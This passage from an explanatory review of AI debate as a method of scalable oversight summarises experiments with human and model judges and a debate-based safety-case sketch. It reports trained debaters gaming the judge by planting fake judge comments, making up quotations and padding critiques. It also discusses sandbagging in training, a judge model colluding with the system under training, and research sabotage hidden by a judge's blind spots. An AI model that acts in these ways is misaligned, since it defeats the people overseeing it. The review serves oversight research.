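The readers in the New York experiments had no prior opinion about the stories, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects on which people hold mistaken beliefs. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably accept that US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half the participants began with a false general belief of this kind.

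Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words and no hidden text. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (*p* = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for debate with human judges, and judges did switch from a wrong answer to a right one more often than the reverse. But the judges started below 50 per cent, which left plenty of room for improvement, and their final accuracy was low. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers from 92 people, and with a group that small, the margin of error runs from about 47 to 68 per cent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people who have read a debate do better than a coin toss.

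Combining several people's verdicts helped more. With a majority vote over grouped judgments, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

Highly confident judges were also right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3 per cent of judgments after the debate were right. The figure was 75 per cent among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but they made little more than a quarter of the judgments.

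Language models gave mixed results as judges of the same debates. With no false belief planted in the judge, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that may be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. In other tests, the judge was instructed to hold a false belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1. These last figures are hard to interpret, because a model that keeps to a planted belief may just be following its instructions.

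### Training debaters against a judge

The debaters in these experiments were people or already trained models, but debate is meant to be a training method. Training can be a harder test of the judge, because the debaters keep whatever habits win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stayed fixed during training. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task any better.

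In the baseline, Alice solves a mathematics problem and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, Bob criticises her solution before the judge decides. One model plays both Alice and Bob. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

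With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without Bob, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and direct training. The stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

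Bob also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques, and in early trials he won nearly every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of between 50 and 150 words, though these also keep him from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debaters will manipulate the judge unless the rules restrain them. A similar experiment that year by Wells and colleagues, as they describe it, also made answers more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

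A second set of runs used a judge who couldn't reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. In these runs, Bob made up quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy nearly back to what it was with the stronger judge. So an extra turn can make up for some of a judge's weakness, even when the debaters behave badly in that turn.

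The researchers also rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was on, but he made slow progress. When they rewarded him only for classifying solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it accurately. The difficulty was in persuading the judge, which is a problem for debate because it relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell.

### Checking a handful of sub-claims

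Few of these experiments test decomposition. In most, the debate lasts a few rounds and the judge decides on the whole answer rather than on one leaf. Guan and Hou's training runs with prover-estimator debate are an exception. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) is another. In it, a prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports the answer with three to five sub-claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the argument, reject it, or challenge the sub-claim it finds most suspicious. The prover then defends that sub-claim or changes its answer.

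Sedoc and colleagues wanted to know which answers a user could rely on. They counted an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it. They used Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Answers counted as reliable | Right, among these | Right, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
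| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

In the last row, as in the earlier simulations with these two models, the answers that passed were less likely to be right than the others. The researchers attribute this to Haiku challenging what it partly understood and accepting what it couldn't evaluate at all. A judge outside its competence can therefore be worse than no judge. Splitting claims into sub-claims didn't help here because each sub-claim was still too hard for the verifier.

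A simple vote without a verifier did well by comparison. Sonnet 4.6 answered each GPQA question eight times, and all eight answers agreed on 72 per cent of the questions. Those unanimous answers were right 91.5 per cent of the time. This is more accurate than the first row of the table but covers slightly fewer questions, and it takes eight calls to the model instead of about three. The two methods catch different mistakes, and answers that both trusted were right 96.3 per cent of the time.

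The method assumes that the prover defends the answer it believes is best, so the results don't cover deliberate deception. The trees are also tiny, with one split into at most five parts. The verifier can therefore read everything, and an obfuscated argument can't be hidden in an unread part.

### Errors that repetition removes, and errors that it doesn't

A judge can make two kinds of error at the last step. Random errors vary from one attempt to the next, as when a tired reader overlooks a word. Systematic errors go in the same direction every time, as when most people share a mistaken intuition about melting ice.

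Suppose that one question in five is a trap, and that each judge has a 90 per cent chance of answering an ordinary question correctly but only a 40 per cent chance with a trap. Suppose also that the judges' errors are independent within each kind of question. The table shows how often a majority vote is right.

| Judges | Ordinary questions | Trap questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
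| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 24.7% | 84.9% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 80.4% |

Extra judges almost eliminate mistakes on the ordinary questions, but they make a wrong verdict more likely on the trap questions. As the panel grows, overall accuracy rises by about 5 points and then falls back to where it started. These figures assume that traps remain one question in five. If trained debaters learn to steer towards traps, the middle column applies, and a panel of 11 would be right only a quarter of the time.

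Language models that act as judges share many of their errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors within juries of copies of one Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 on a standard test. By the formula used earlier for overlapping criteria, nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.05 independent ones. MiniMax models were stronger judges, and errors within their juries had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71. At 0.7, nine judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Errors were still not independent in juries that mixed models from different families.

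In their training experiment, Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for eight verdicts on every solution and used the average as the reward, which removes most of the random variation. The Alice who faced no critic still learned to exploit the judge, because impersonating the judge worked on all eight attempts.

Carro and colleagues enlarged their panels of model judges from three to seven and found no significant improvement in any format. Discussion could also lead judges to abandon right answers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge who alone held a wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, lone judges gave up the right answer 18.7 per cent of the time and switched to it 25.8 per cent of the time. The difference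 between the two kinds of panel was clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three.

Judges also tend to err towards approval. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, 60 to 65 per cent of the best three judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns a reward, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

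### Confirmation bias

A judge who knows the AI's answer, and knows that the AI is usually right, has a reason to accept that answer. Recchia and colleagues tested how strong this tendency is. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that it was right on exactly three out of four.

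People initially scored about 55 per cent, only slightly above chance. After talking to the model they scored 71 per cent, below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying its answers. On average, they moved towards its answer even when that answer was wrong, although by less than when it was right.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which resembles a one-round debate. These participants were more accurate than the other half on questions the model got wrong. But the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so the arguments gave no clear advantage overall (73 per cent accuracy compared with 69).

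In a second study, people looked up the model's claims online, and some of them also got research advice from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Time and a search engine therefore don't necessarily remove the bias, because people may look for evidence that the answer is right and find some.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. They found signs that people had relied on their own knowledge when they knew a fact that the model didn't, and had otherwise deferred to it. That advantage will shrink as models learn more.

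The debate experiments mostly avoid this problem by design, because an adviser who is wrong half the time gives the judge no reason to defer. A deployed system might be right 99 per cent of the time, and a judge who approved everything would then be 99 per cent accurate without catching any errors. A test of a judge for such a system therefore has to report how often the judge notices a wrong answer, separately from overall accuracy.

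Judges may also do better when the last question is about something concrete. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sorted judges' written reasons for their verdicts and found that judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate. However, the groups were small, and some cases were easier than others.

### Steering round the judge's blind spots

Geoffrey Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) considers the case, described earlier, in which nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong. The protocol then has to avoid relying on the judge's answers to those questions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), Irving and his co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute suggest that a debater could block a question on which they expect people to be biased, and the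 debate would continue elsewhere. Debaters may be good at spotting such questions because they have learned to predict the judge.

A liar could use the same rule to block the question that would expose the lie, so whether blocking is safe depends on the aggregator. Suppose a claim needs all 100 of its parts, one part is false, and each debater may block one question. If Alice is lying and knows which part is false, she can block it and avoid being caught. In the earlier example, Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but at least 17 of those 66 don't. If she blocks one, at least 16 false sub-claims remain among the other 65, and a random pick still finds one about a quarter of the time. An honest debater with that much support can also give up a paper that the judge would misread and still have enough. So blocking suits the same arguments that prover-estimator debate can handle,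 those that a few errors can't overturn.

Another proposal is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues credit this idea to Irving and the Institute, and their own results suggest that it helps more when the judges are people than when they are copies of a model.

### The judge in a full safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a hypothetical AI system, somewhat more capable than people, that does research inside an AI company. The danger they focus on is sabotage, such as faked results. The system works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

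1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the developers keep training the system on debates about its work.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to unacceptable harm.

The judge enters the argument at claim 2. Nobody can compare the system's answers with the truth directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with *M*, a computation that expands every possible argument and counter-argument and uses the judge's answer at every leaf. *M* is far too large to run. If debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and *M* is nearly always right, then the system is nearly always right too, but all the evidence *M* uses comes from the judge.

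The sketch therefore assumes "good human input". In practice, a model that predicts human verdicts would judge most of the debates, so people must make only limited systematic errors on the questions that arise, and the model must copy their judgments faithfully. The authors expect random errors to average out during training, but think justifying the rest of the assumption will be among the hardest parts of the case. Trials in mathematics could measure people's errors against known answers, but the results might not carry over to subjects without known answers. The judge model could also deliberately misrepresent people's views, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

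A made-up example shows how a blind spot in the judge could make claim 4 false. Suppose the system takes 20,000 actions in a session and needs at least 100 bad ones to sabotage a paper without anyone noticing. If debate training holds the error rate to 0.1 per cent, about 20 actions are bad and claim 4 holds. But if the judge also has a blind spot that covers another 1 per cent of actions, there could be 220 bad actions, more than enough for the sabotage. The developers would still measure an error rate of 0.1 per cent, because they rely on the same judge.

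The final check on the paper has the same weakness. In the sketch, a version of the system would debate the paper's truth *n* times, and the paper would be used only if it passed every time. A consistent bias in the judge would affect all *n* debates.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong case along these lines. Claim 1 requires evidence that the system isn't holding back strategies during training so that they won't be reinforced, and no one knows how to get that evidence. For claim 2, they leave the evidence for stability blank, and they don't know what level of systematic error would be low enough. They also worry that researchers' judgment about which ideas are promising may be hard to defend in explicit steps. Claim 4 fails wherever a few mistakes can do great harm, and they expect this to be true of the most dangerous systems.

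The sketch also relied on prover-estimator debate before its proof had appeared, and the first published proof contained the error in the definition of stability described earlier. The argument can use the corrected theorem, but that theorem only limits how often a well-trained system disagrees with the judge's own answers, so the argument still needs the assumption about good human input.
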